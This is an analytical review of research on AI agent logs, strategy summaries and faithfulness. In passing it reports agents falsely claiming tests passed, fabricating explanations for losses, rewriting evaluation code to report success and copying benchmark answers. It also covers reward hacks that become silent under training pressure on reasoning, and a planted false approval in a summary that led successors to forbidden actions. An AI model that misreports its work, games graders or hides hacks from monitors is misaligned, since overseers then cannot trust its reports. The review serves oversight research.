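Small samples also make it hard to tell a real difference from chance. Gao and colleagues noticed a run in which the agent wrote that it ought to test its change, said it could not, and submitted anyway. They then looked for this pattern in 32 runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. If five such runs were distributed at random among the 32, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three.

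Badertdinov and Golubev controlled for chance better. They took 60 pairs of agents with the same scaffold and almost the same success rate, and compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions and the share spent exploring. In 58 pairs, the agents differed on at least three measures. When the researchers split repeated runs of the same agent into two halves, the halves differed on three or more measures less than 1% of the time. Agents with nearly equal scores can therefore work quite differently, although the paired agents may also have solved different tasks.

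### Separating the model from the scaffold

Rombaut read the source code of 13 coding scaffolds and found that they gave the model between 0 and 37 tools, with control loops ranging from fixed pipelines to tree search. If each model runs in its own scaffold, a difference in behaviour could come from either the model or the scaffold, and Rombaut criticises earlier log studies, including Bouzenia and Pradel's, for not separating the two. One of Bouzenia and Pradel's three agents also worked on a different benchmark from the other two. Gao and colleagues also compared agents on different tasks, with one solving maths word problems and the other two fixing software. One of the software agents, HyperAgent, had the highest share of "reflecting" tags, but apparently none of its 100 sampled runs had solved the task, so the extra reflection may have come from failure.

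The success rates that Mehtiyev and Assunção report for two models, each in two scaffolds, show what a full comparison adds:

| | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% | 70.4% |

Comparing only the older model in SWE-agent with the newer one in OpenHands gives a gap of 36.8 points, which can't be divided between model and scaffold. With all four combinations, we can see that switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands added 19.4 points for the older model and 3.8 for the newer one. Switching to the newer model added 33.0 points in SWE-agent and 17.4 in OpenHands. The effect of the model therefore depends on the scaffold, and vice versa.

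Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model matters more than the scaffold. They also point out that agents with the same model got the same outcome on 71–93% of tasks, against 47–88% for agents with the same scaffold. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because low agreement partly reflects the gap in success rates. In SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6% of tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1%, so they could have agreed on at most 48.5% of tasks.

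Even a same-model comparison has limits, because switching scaffolds changes the prompt, the tools and the stopping rules at once. Rombaut suggests holding the model fixed and changing only one component, such as how the scaffold shortens old context.

Reasoning effort also needs to be held fixed. When Badertdinov and Golubev compared Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at the lowest and highest effort settings they tested, its average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4. The share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Because the effort setting was deliberately varied while the tasks stayed the same, the comparison supports an input-level causal claim that changing the setting changed the agent's behaviour.

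### Which "why" questions a log can answer

Kirgis and colleagues say that logs alone reveal how and why an agent got its result. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) studied 408 runs of several models in one scaffold. They take nearly the opposite view, that logs record what an agent did but do not by themselves explain why it chose those moves. Both views can be right because some causes of a result lie outside the model and others inside it.

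Kirgis and colleagues' main case is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff for simulated passengers. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the logs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had answer keys that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

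The human checks were essential because GPT-5, one of the two models, flagged 35 tasks as flawed, and only about two-thirds of those were on the researchers' final list of 25. Even careful human readers disagreed on some tasks, with a separate manual review by Amazon differing from the researchers' on nine of the 50.

Excluding the flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, with no new runs. The two averages imply that agents passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks on all five attempts, so excluding them was bound to nearly double the score. The increase is good evidence that the original score was misleading, but it does not show that the agents could have done the 25 flawed tasks. Testing that would require repairing the tasks and running the agents again.

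The log showed why some correct work received no credit. In one task, a type error made the grader reject the right actions. Because the grader is ordinary software and its inputs are saved, anyone can fix the error and regrade the same submission to see exactly how it would have scored, without running the model again.

Other outside causes are nearly as easy to establish. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. A log can show that an agent found the answer and submitted it, which is enough to disqualify the score, but not whether the agent would have solved the task unaided. For tool errors, a failed import in the log suggests a cause, which a small repair can test. In one case Kirgis and colleagues cite, the research group Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% by installing missing Python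 packages.

Explanations that lie in the model are harder to establish from logs alone. Kirgis and colleagues also measured how often simulated passengers talked agents into breaking airline policy, and found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instructed a language model to judge whether the passenger's persuasion caused the violation, but in practice it checks whether the violation followed the pressure and granted what the passenger wanted. Some agents might have broken the policy on a polite first request. Running the same tasks with passengers who do not push would test this, and the researchers' own rule against causal claims without an experiment seems to require such a test.

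Mehtiyev and Assunção's conclusions go further beyond their records. They examined 12 tasks that all 19 agents failed, even though the tasks needed only small fixes. The best agents found the right file every time, but the researchers attributed ten of the failures to poor architectural judgement, usually because the agent had treated a symptom instead of the root cause. In one case, a plotting library doubled an image's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it. The agent changed how four display files handled resolution, but the accepted fix was three lines in the code that saves the image.

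The log and the patches show where the agents made their changes. The researchers attribute the pattern to an "architectural reasoning gap", but the bug reports may have directed agents to the symptom, or the hidden tests may have required behaviour that the reports never specified. The fixes for these tasks did have to pass about twice as many tests as those for similar tasks that every agent solved. Rerunning the agents after adding a sentence about the right part of the code to each report would help to separate these explanations. Claims about what an agent wanted are even harder to support and need separate evidence.

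### Blaming one step

Developers often want to know which step made a run fail. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) define the root cause as the first departure from a correct run, and assign it to the model, the scaffold, the environment or the grader. They collected 50 failed runs, whose logs were typically 286,000 tokens long, had people label the root causes, and tested whether language models could find them.

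The models tended to settle on a plausible culprit before they had read much of the log. Claude Opus 4.8 first scored 0.471 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. When the researchers asked it to reconsider over three more rounds, its score rose only to 0.479. When they told it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not read, its score reached 0.608. GPT-5.5 improved equally with either instruction. On much shorter logs, where little was left to read, the extra rounds generally made both models less accurate, apparently because they abandoned correct answers.

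Even a perfect score would only mean that the model agreed with the human labellers. The labellers identified the first serious error by reading the logs, and nobody corrected that step and reran the agent to see whether it would then succeed. Some agents recover from an early mistake, and others would still fail if it were corrected.

Raj and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasoning of many of the agents' models is hidden. The error may have happened there and only become visible several steps later, so they describe their results as attribution "over the observable record". Suppose the routing agent misreads the distance units in its hidden reasoning and writes a bad formula ten steps later. The log reader will identify the formula as the error. A developer will still know which line to repair, but the agent may misread the units again on the next run.

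### Checking what the agent reports

Action logs are most reliable for checking the agent's own account, provided the scaffold writes them as it executes each call. While fixing one bug, RepairAgent wrote that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed, then wrote in the next step that the bug was still there. The saved test output can show which statement was true. Bouzenia and Pradel compared each recorded result with the thought that followed, and judged that RepairAgent and OpenHands had misread the result in about 3% of cases.

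A complete log can also show that an agent did not run the tests it reported running. If the log contains no test call, the report is false, unless the parser missed the call or a script ran the tests without a separate entry. Badertdinov and Golubev's audit did not measure how many actions its parser missed, so a reader should search the raw log before concluding that the report is false.

An agent's report can be true and still mislead. HyperAgent was repairing Django, a web framework, and could not get its tests to run. It wrote a small imitation of the relevant component, tested that, and reported that the test passed. The log confirms the report, but HyperAgent never tested the real code. Someone has to check what the command did as well as whether it succeeded.

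The agent must also be unable to alter the record. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents rewrote evaluation code to report success regardless of their performance. An agent could likewise alter a log file in a folder it can edit, so it is safer to record calls outside its workspace. It is also safer to save the files and network traffic, because one logged command can launch a script that does many things.

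## How accurately strategy summaries describe a run

An action log can show that an agent never ran the tests it reported, but a strategy summary usually makes other kinds of claims too. For example, "Greedy search is stuck, switching to beam search" describes a situation, implies a reason and states a decision. Each part can be wrong while the others are right, and some parts are much easier to check against saved records than others. A summary's accuracy is also separate from its influence, since a false summary can steer the agent's later steps as well as a true one.

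### Four ways a summary can fail

| Failure | Example from the routing task | Can an action log expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| False report of actions | The agent writes that it tried beam search on all 20 maps, but it ran 3 | Yes |
| Omitted influence | A comment in the starter code recommended beam search, and the summary doesn't mention it | No; the log shows only that the agent read the comment |
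| Reason made up afterwards | The agent had already settled on beam search and then cited the flat scores | No |
| Detail lost in compression | "Beam search helped" leaves out that it helped at one setting out of four | Sometimes, if the missing detail was an action or a result |

In the third row, "afterwards" means after the model settled on its choice, which may have happened in hidden reasoning well before the tool call. You therefore can't tell from the order of log entries that a reason was invented. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between chain-of-thought text that takes part in the model's computation and text that mainly rationalises the result.

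Every summary leaves things out, so an omission counts as a failure only if including the missing detail would change what a reader concludes. Readers can recover a missing test result from the log, but not a consideration that the agent weighed in hidden reasoning and never wrote down.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer, and urges researchers who use traces as evidence to test for this and report the result. By that definition, a summary can pass every check against the log and still be unfaithful. Proving that a summary is wrong also doesn't show how it went wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which studies models that misrepresent material in the summaries they write, notes that two models can produce identical unfaithful summaries through entirely different reasoning.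 Its classification includes a category for cases where the reasoning complies with the task but the output does not.

### Poker agents and their own arithmetic

Poker makes some of these failures measurable because a program can calculate a reasonable move. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and compared each agent's reasoning, stated decision and action. The reference move depended on the agent's equity (its estimated chance of winning) and the pot odds (the amount needed to call, as a share of the pot after the call). Roughly, an agent should fold if its equity is below the pot odds, call if the two are close, and raise if its equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05.

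Agents almost always did what they said they would do, but only one of two ways of measuring this brought it out:

| Model | Mismatch when a parser infers the decision from free text | Mismatch when the agent states it on a labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33.3% | 0.0% |

The parser searched for phrases such as "should raise" and often picked up an option that the agent had mentioned and rejected. In 24% to 56% of decisions, depending on the model, it found no conclusion. If a study reports that agents contradict their stated plans a quarter of the time, the apparent contradictions may therefore be parser errors.

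The low figures come from an easy case, however, because the labelled line appears just before the action in the same completion, which leaves little room for the two to diverge. When a summary sets out a plan for the next twenty steps, the agent has many more chances to depart from it. In Qu and Chen's benchmark, for example, some portfolios did not follow their agents' stated analysis.

Wang found much bigger problems between the reasoning and the decision. In a separate 50-hand run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. In one hand, it put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25, and correctly worked out that the rule was to raise when equity was above 0.30. It then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" 0.30 and called.

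In 65% of the mistakes that Wang could interpret, the agent stated the right rule and plausible numbers but then drew the wrong conclusion. The agent matched the reference in 60.6% of its 791 decisions, so these errors affected at most about a quarter of all decisions. In 97% of these errors, the stated rule implied a raise but the agent did something more passive. Random slips in arithmetic would not produce such a lopsided pattern.

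In these hands the written argument cannot explain the decision, because it leads to a different one, so something else must have influenced the model. Wang suggests that cautious, qualitative judgement overrode the rule. Alternatively, the model may have learned better poker habits than this crude rule, which requires a raise whenever equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05. The record doesn't show what the other influence was.

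Wang also reports that putting the rule in the prompt did not help the agents follow it, and concludes that they know the rule but have trouble applying it. The test is weak because the agents in this condition had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and their prompt told them to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds. An agent that called with a strong hand followed its prompt but still lost marks for differing from the reference.

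### Explanations for losing

Agents that improve a program over many rounds have to explain results as well as decisions. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) ran 1,680 programming tournaments between eight models. In each round the agents edited their programs, which then competed at games such as BattleSnake, where each program steers a snake around a grid and tries to survive. Between rounds the agents kept only what they had saved in their files, and their only new information was the record of earlier games. An auditor can therefore compare an agent's explanation of a loss with nearly everything the agent could have known about it.

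GPT-5 audited the runs, and three of the researchers labelled 100 of them by hand to check its judgements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about why it had lost a game in more than 17% of rounds on average, and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. Typically, an agent read only the opening lines of one game record, stopping well before the decisive moment, and then said why it had lost. In effect it reported a finding it had never made, which is a version of the false report and shows up in the log for the same reason.

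An unsupported claim may still be true, because an agent can guess correctly. An agent that offers no explanation also makes no unsupported claims, so a low rate may only mean that the agent explained little. The audit's two other questions help with this. In more than 65% of rounds for each model outside the Claude Sonnet family, and almost 80% for o3, nothing the agent had seen could justify its edits. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about a fifth.

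These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be more careful. The method should still work on them, and it suits strategy summaries well. For each cause a summary states, a reader can look for the command whose output could have revealed it.

### What counts as thinking about an opponent

A reader also has to interpret a summary before checking whether it is true. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, collected 31,949 short rationales from models playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. After every round, the match had a known 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament. Each agent wrote its reasoning and then its move.

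Two older language models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, coded a 10% sample. They agreed 86.6% of the time on whether a rationale modelled the opponent. Both coded most rationales as yes, so they would often have agreed by chance, and correcting for this leaves only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The Google model required a hypothesis about the opponent's type, such as "they seem to be playing Tit-for-Tat", while the Anthropic model counted any reaction to the opponent's earlier moves.

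The difference in definitions has a large effect on the results. The first coder found opponent modelling in 73.0% of rationales and the second in 85.5%, while the Google and OpenAI agents differed by only 1.3 percentage points on the cases where both coders agreed. The measured rate therefore depends more on who coded the rationales than on which agent wrote them.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales are part of the decision. They point out that the content of the rationales varies with events and with the moves that follow. For example, when an opponent had just defected, OpenAI's agents retaliated 76.2% of the time if they modelled the opponent in their rationale, and never if they did not. But the match history could shape both the move and the rationale, so these correlations fit the common-cause model just as well as the steering model.

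The better evidence comes from mistakes. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Google's agent cooperated on only 2.2% of its moves. For one of these moves, its rationale gave the expected length of the match as 4 rounds, which would be right for a 25% chance of ending. The correct figure was 1.33. Cooperating makes more sense in a longer match, so the move fits the mistaken rationale better than the real situation, as one would expect if the rationale had guided the move. But this is a single case, and an inclination to cooperate could have produced the miscalculation. Correcting the number and sampling the move again would test whether the rationale affected the choice.

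A second example is less persuasive. After its opponent defected, an OpenAI agent wrote that both sides had always cooperated, and then it cooperated. The more advanced OpenAI model cooperated after 16% to 47% of the rounds in which an opponent exploited it, depending on the tournament, so the match between the agent's statement and its move could easily be chance.

### How far to trust a model that grades explanations

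Most of these studies need a language model as a reader, because 30,000 rationales are too many to read by hand. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such readers on another set of poker games. Agents had to explain each move before making it, and the readers scored how well the explanation fitted the move and the state of the game. Their scores correlated only weakly, between 0.29 and 0.39, with a rule-based check. That check covered only the decisions, not the reasoning, so the weak correlation can't show which of the two was wrong.

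The auditors did much better with coarse questions. When they judged whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated an opponent's traits, such as aggressiveness, they were right at least 94.8% of the time. It seems safer to ask model readers questions with two or three possible answers than to ask them for scores out of ten.

The same study found that explanations were mostly faithful before the shared cards appeared and much more often "rationalised" afterwards. The "rationalised" label covers contradictions, implausible justifications and missing beliefs, so it identifies explanations that fit the game badly. It does not show that the agent made up its reason after choosing, and an invented reason that happened to fit the cards would be labelled faithful.

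A fuller explanation also does not show that the model decided differently. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an expert's step-by-step method for human rights cases. Law students' ratings of how thorough its reasoning was rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but it predicted one fewer of the 22 cases correctly.

### Influences that go unmentioned

To show that a summary omits an influence, a researcher must first establish the influence without relying on the summary. The usual method is to plant something in the context, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the model mentions it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) applies this idea to a model's own reasoning and finds that models do not acknowledge that text in their reasoning shaped their answer. Asking an agent afterwards why it made a decision may therefore miss a cause that is in its own transcript.

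Training can make omissions more common. To estimate the effect of direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing training run for reward hacks, which exploit flaws in the grading to earn a good grade without doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while solution features associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

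If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260, silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted only the discussed hacks would have reported a 10% drop in hacking when the total had risen. Google could see the change because it also examined the solutions.

This was a small run that did not feed into any production model. In a comparable run without the pressure on the model's thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the drop. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found a related effect in models trained with faulty rewards. Their reasoning either looked compliant or shrank to short, uninformative phrases while their outputs exploited the reward. On a measure of how much the reasoning revealed,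 no combination of model and task scored above 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Using a stronger model to read the reasoning raised scores by only about 0.1 on average, presumably because the text no longer contained the information.

Both results concern chains of thought, which developers can shield from such pressure. Strategy summaries are harder to shield because they are part of the output that graders and users judge. So if a later version of an agent reports fewer shortcuts, it may be taking fewer or leaving more of them out, and readers can't determine which from the summaries alone.

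### Do providers' summaries match the hidden reasoning?

A provider's reasoning summary can mislead because the hidden chain of thought was unfaithful or because the summariser left something out. Few studies have tested directly for omissions, since providers withhold the original reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared 33 summaries from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the underlying reasoning on competition maths problems. It found that the summaries were heavily compressed, and that one covered only how to format the answer.

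That sample is too small to give an error rate, and results on maths problems are weak evidence of how a summariser would treat an agent's plan to game its grader. But the sample is enough to rule out the common inference that a model gave the grader little or no thought if its reasoning summary does not mention it. With an open-weight model, researchers could measure what summaries leave out by saving full chains of thought, having another model summarise them and counting which considerations appear in the summaries.

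### The older argument about human reports

Psychologists had a similar dispute about how well people can explain their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to its causes. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves much as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite this work as one reason to check agents' explanations from outside.

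K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that reports are good evidence when people say what they are attending to, during the task or immediately after it, without explaining or justifying their thoughts. In their view, many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson described came from asking people about things they had never attended to, or asking too late.

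The advice to ask for contents instead of explanations also works well for agents. A reader can check an agent's answers to "What did you run, what did it return and what will you do next?" against the log. If asked "Why did you switch?", the agent may give the kind of plausible story that Nisbett and Wilson warned about.

The condition about timing also applies to agents, but in a different way. An agent does not gradually forget its early steps, and it can reread them a hundred steps later. But once the scaffold has cut or condensed those steps, the agent has to reconstruct them. It therefore matters whether the relevant material was still in context when the agent wrote its summary.

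The concept of attention is harder to apply to a language model. Ericsson and Simon used a theory of short-term memory to determine which information a person could report. Nobody has an equivalent theory of which activations a model can put into words. The closest substitute is the model's written reasoning, and models evidently do not always acknowledge even what they wrote there.

They assumed that simply thinking aloud slows people down but does not change the course of their thinking. That assumption fails for language models, because everything a model writes becomes input for what it writes next. A scaffold that requires a reason for every change may therefore produce a different run than a scaffold that does not.

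Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess the reasons for other people's choices, and the guesses closely resembled the explanations given by the people who had made the choices. A researcher can run a similar test by giving a second model the task and the scores, without the agent's summary, and asking why an agent might switch to beam search. If its answer is also "because greedy search is stuck", the agent's summary contains nothing that an outsider could not have guessed. The summary may still be correct, but the fact that the agent wrote it adds little evidence that it is.

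### What summaries are good for

Summaries are still useful. Agents produce them anyway, so they take almost no extra computation, whereas replaying a run many times takes a lot and is often impossible. Summaries also help a reader find the few steps worth examining in a log of several hundred thousand tokens. In Wang's poker games, a clearly stated decision matched the next action at least 98% of the time.

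Strategy summaries are most useful as predictions of what the agent will do next. A reader can score a statement such as "Switching to beam search" against the next program version without determining the agent's inner reasons. The scaffold should make the agent write its decision on a line that software can read. The poker results suggest predicting from the stated decision rather than the argument for it, because the argument often supported a different move.

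A prediction based on the summary also has to be more accurate than a guess made without it. OpenAI's more advanced agent cooperated on 88% of its moves in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with a 10% chance of ending, so anyone who always predicted cooperation would have been right 88% of the time without reading any rationales.

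## Whether a summary steers what the agent does next

Once the scaffold copies "greedy search is stuck, switching to beam search" into later prompts, that sentence may change some of the agent's choices. Even a true summary has no effect if the agent would have done the same thing without it, perhaps because the flat scores are still in context. If the agent has nothing to check the summary against, a false one can have a large effect.

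A summary sometimes steers what the agent does next and sometimes doesn't. *Computation, Not Memory* gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of which files were locked, just before it had to choose a command without reasoning first. The share of its attempted moves and deletions that broke a lock fell only from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when the agent wrote its own reasoning. The table also made the agent attempt more moves and deletions, so the number of violations over 400 prompts rose from 21 to 32.

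Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied summaries that an agent writes for its successor when its context is cut. In some of them, Chu planted a false approval for a forbidden action. The successor took that action in 53 of 142 runs, but in only 1 of 142 when neutral filler replaced the approval.

### Lessons that agents seem to ignore

The largest study of this question, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found mostly the first pattern. It tested agents that store experience from past tasks and retrieve it for new ones, without any change to the model's weights. The stored experience consists of raw histories, which are step-by-step records of successful runs, and condensed lessons, which are short pieces of advice that a model draws from successes and failures. The lessons closely resemble strategy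 summaries.

The study covered four frameworks. ExpeL builds its store of experience in advance, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory add to theirs as they go. G-Memory serves teams of agents, and ReasoningBank supplies only lessons. The 13 models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the nine environments included question answering, maths, simulated household chores and web tasks. The researchers altered the stored text in these ways:

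| Change | Raw histories | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Heading stays, contents go | Heading stays, contents go |
| Shuffle | Steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Key words altered |
| Irrelevant | Histories from unrelated tasks | Generalities such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | Not used | Strings of symbols |

Changing the raw histories usually lowers an agent's success rate. On ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks, G-Memory with Qwen3-235B-A22B succeeded 78.4% of the time. Replacing the curated histories with irrelevant ones lowered the rate to 47.8%, a loss of 41 tasks. Replacing the lessons with filler lowered it to 77.6%, a loss of one task. Shuffling the histories that the agents had collected themselves lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored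 53% with the original lessons and between 47% and 56% with changed ones, depending on the change.

Larger models did better overall but were no more sensitive to changes in the lessons. In ExpeL each model writes its own lessons, so the lessons that the larger models ignored were presumably better than those of the smaller models.

Some of the changes are cruder tests than their names suggest. In the printed example of an irrelevant history, a question about where someone's father was born leads to searches for two mathematicians and the final answer "yes". An agent that imitates this will do badly, so the drop in performance shows that agents use histories, but part of the drop may come from following a nonsensical example rather than from losing a good one. The corrupted lesson, by contrast, is changed too little, since most of its advice is still readable.

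On two further question-answering benchmarks, even the raw histories made little difference. These are the percentages of 100 questions that Qwen3-32B answered exactly:

| Experience supplied | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 | 48 |
| Raw histories changed in three ways | 63–65 | 43–47 |
| Lessons changed in four ways | 63–65 | 44–47 |

Zhao and colleagues infer that the model already knew enough to answer. That is plausible, but the scores are noisy. All seven changes lowered Qwen3-32B's Musique score, while six of the seven raised Qwen3-14B's, two of them by 7 points.

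### A useful summary whose content goes unused

ReasoningBank has no raw histories, so it can be used to test whether the agents neglected the lessons because the raw histories were more informative. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. But corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols, made little difference and sometimes helped slightly.

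To see what this means, one has to separate two comparisons:

usefulness = success with lessons − success with no lessons

content effect = success with lessons − success with filler

The difference between them is the effect of having any text at all in that place:

usefulness = content effect + (success with filler − success with no lessons).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent succeeds on 45% of tasks with its lessons, 44% with filler and 38% with nothing. The lessons raise the success rate by 7 points, but their content accounts for only 1 of them. The other 6 come from having a block of text under a heading about past experience. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence or style of the text may be responsible. Perhaps the heading makes the agent proceed more carefully, but nobody has tested that.

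A developer who only compared runs with and without the lessons would find the 7-point difference and conclude that the agent was learning from experience. The content effect is also open to doubt, because measuring it this way assumes that filler is neutral. If a line of symbols makes the agent act more cautiously, filler will raise the score and the comparison will understate how much the lessons matter.

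### What an unchanged score leaves open

Zhao and colleagues say an agent uses its experience faithfully if changing the experience changes its behaviour. But they mostly measure the success rate, which can stay the same even when the agent behaves quite differently.

Their own error analysis suggests that this happened. They sorted the failures on tasks that the ReasoningBank agent had completed without lessons into distraction from the goal, reliance on wrong assumptions and premature conclusions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the published percentages imply at least 84 such failures in 584 tasks. Since the lessons helped overall, even more tasks must have changed from failure to success. Some of these reversals would occur between any two runs of the same agent, but probably not all.

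In one case the agent had to find the refund due on an order cancelled in 2022. It recalled a lesson that "advises against clicking into details if the total is visible", reported the visible total and failed. The agent seems to have used the lesson's content, and this seems to have led to the failure. However, the marking is questionable, because the run without lessons passed by reporting an order that is dated May 2023 in another of the study's examples.

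There is better-measured evidence for the same point from context files, the standing instructions that developers leave in a code repository for agents to read. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without these files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and files written by models did not help. But the files did change what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. Repositories that mention uv are also the ones set up for it, which could explain some of the difference, but agents used uv more on the same tasks when the files were present. With the files, agents also ran more tests, and the model-written files raised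 costs by at least 20%.

The agents therefore followed the text even though it didn't help them succeed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats these as separate findings. Evidence that an agent read and followed a file shows that the agent received the treatment, while task results and costs show whether the treatment was worth having.

An effect on success can also be real but too small to detect. With 100 tasks per condition and success near 50%, a difference between two independent samples has to reach about 14 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the conditions task by task gives more precision. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect above a stated size. After 288 runs, Khatri concluded that the way of supplying context changed correctness by less than 10 to 15 points.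 This supports "no change" within that margin, but it doesn't rule out an effect of 8 points, which would still matter to a developer.

Zhao and colleagues used gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would shift the output, to estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3 models. The lessons scored low, and the history of the current run came to dominate in the later layers. But the calculation covers only the prompt just before the agent's final action, and advice about how to search would have affected the agent much earlier.

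A better measure is the choice that the text is about. In the routing task, a researcher could replace "try beam search" with "try simulated annealing", another search method, and see which algorithm appears in the next version. If the algorithm changes with the sentence, the agent used the content, even if both programs score the same. Knowing when the agent consulted a lesson helps identify which steps to test. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a design in which the agent consults stored experience only when it needs guidance, so its log would show those steps.

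### A stale line that overrides the log

Some models follow a summary even when the evidence against it is in the same prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, tested Jev, a model meant for quick decisions inside agent loops. It reads a situation, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability in a single pass, without writing any text.

The researchers gave Jev logs in which people joined and left projects, and asked which projects one person now belonged to. After sixteen changes, Jev was right 53–80% of the time, depending on the length of the log. When they appended a correct one-line summary, it was always right. When they appended a stale summary that left out the last change, it chose the outdated answer in 61–100% of the items that offered it as an option. Many items did not, so Jev's overall accuracy with stale summaries was 58%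 on logs of up to 8,000 tokens.

Jev followed the stale line more often in longer logs, from 68% of the time at 1,000 tokens to 93% at 20,000. Its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the errors were its own (0.83, where 0.5 is chance), but was barely better than chance when the errors came from the stale line (0.53).

Qwen3.8-27B handled stale summaries much better when it could write out its reasoning first. It answered 42% of the stale-summary items correctly in a single pass and 83% with reasoning. When asked directly whether a stale summary was correct, it rejected 74% of them in a single pass and 95% with reasoning.

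These are isolated decisions, but *Computation, Not Memory* found something similar in an agent acting on its own notes. When a file became locked after the agent had noted it as unlocked, keeping the note in the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 10 to 31 out of 75. Reasoning before acting reduced this only to 21.

### A decision that outlived its statement

A summary can also omit a decision without stopping the agent from acting on it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a case of compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older history with something shorter. A Qwen3.8-27B agent had to keep stray line breaks out of text copied from a terminal program. In its chain of thought, it decided to intercept the program's copy function. Compaction happened before the agent had written any code, and afterwards it told the user that this could not be done.

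The researchers restarted the agent many times from just before that point. Without compaction, it built the interception in all 15 runs. They then tried their own compaction method, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word and a short signature for each tool call, but drops its reasoning. Even when the tool for looking up old history could not return the reasoning either, the agent kept its direction in 40 of 70 runs, compared with 25 of 70 under two other methods, a model-written summary and a digest made by fixed rules.

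The decision was evident from what the agent did right after considering the idea. It wrote that it would check how extensions connect to the terminal interface, and its next searches followed from that. Of the 28 runs that later quoted or paraphrased this message, 21 continued in that direction, compared with 19 of the other 42. Runs that were already likely to continue may have been more likely to quote the message, so this comparison doesn't prove that the message made them continue. The three methods also differ in several ways, and the study covers only one coding session.

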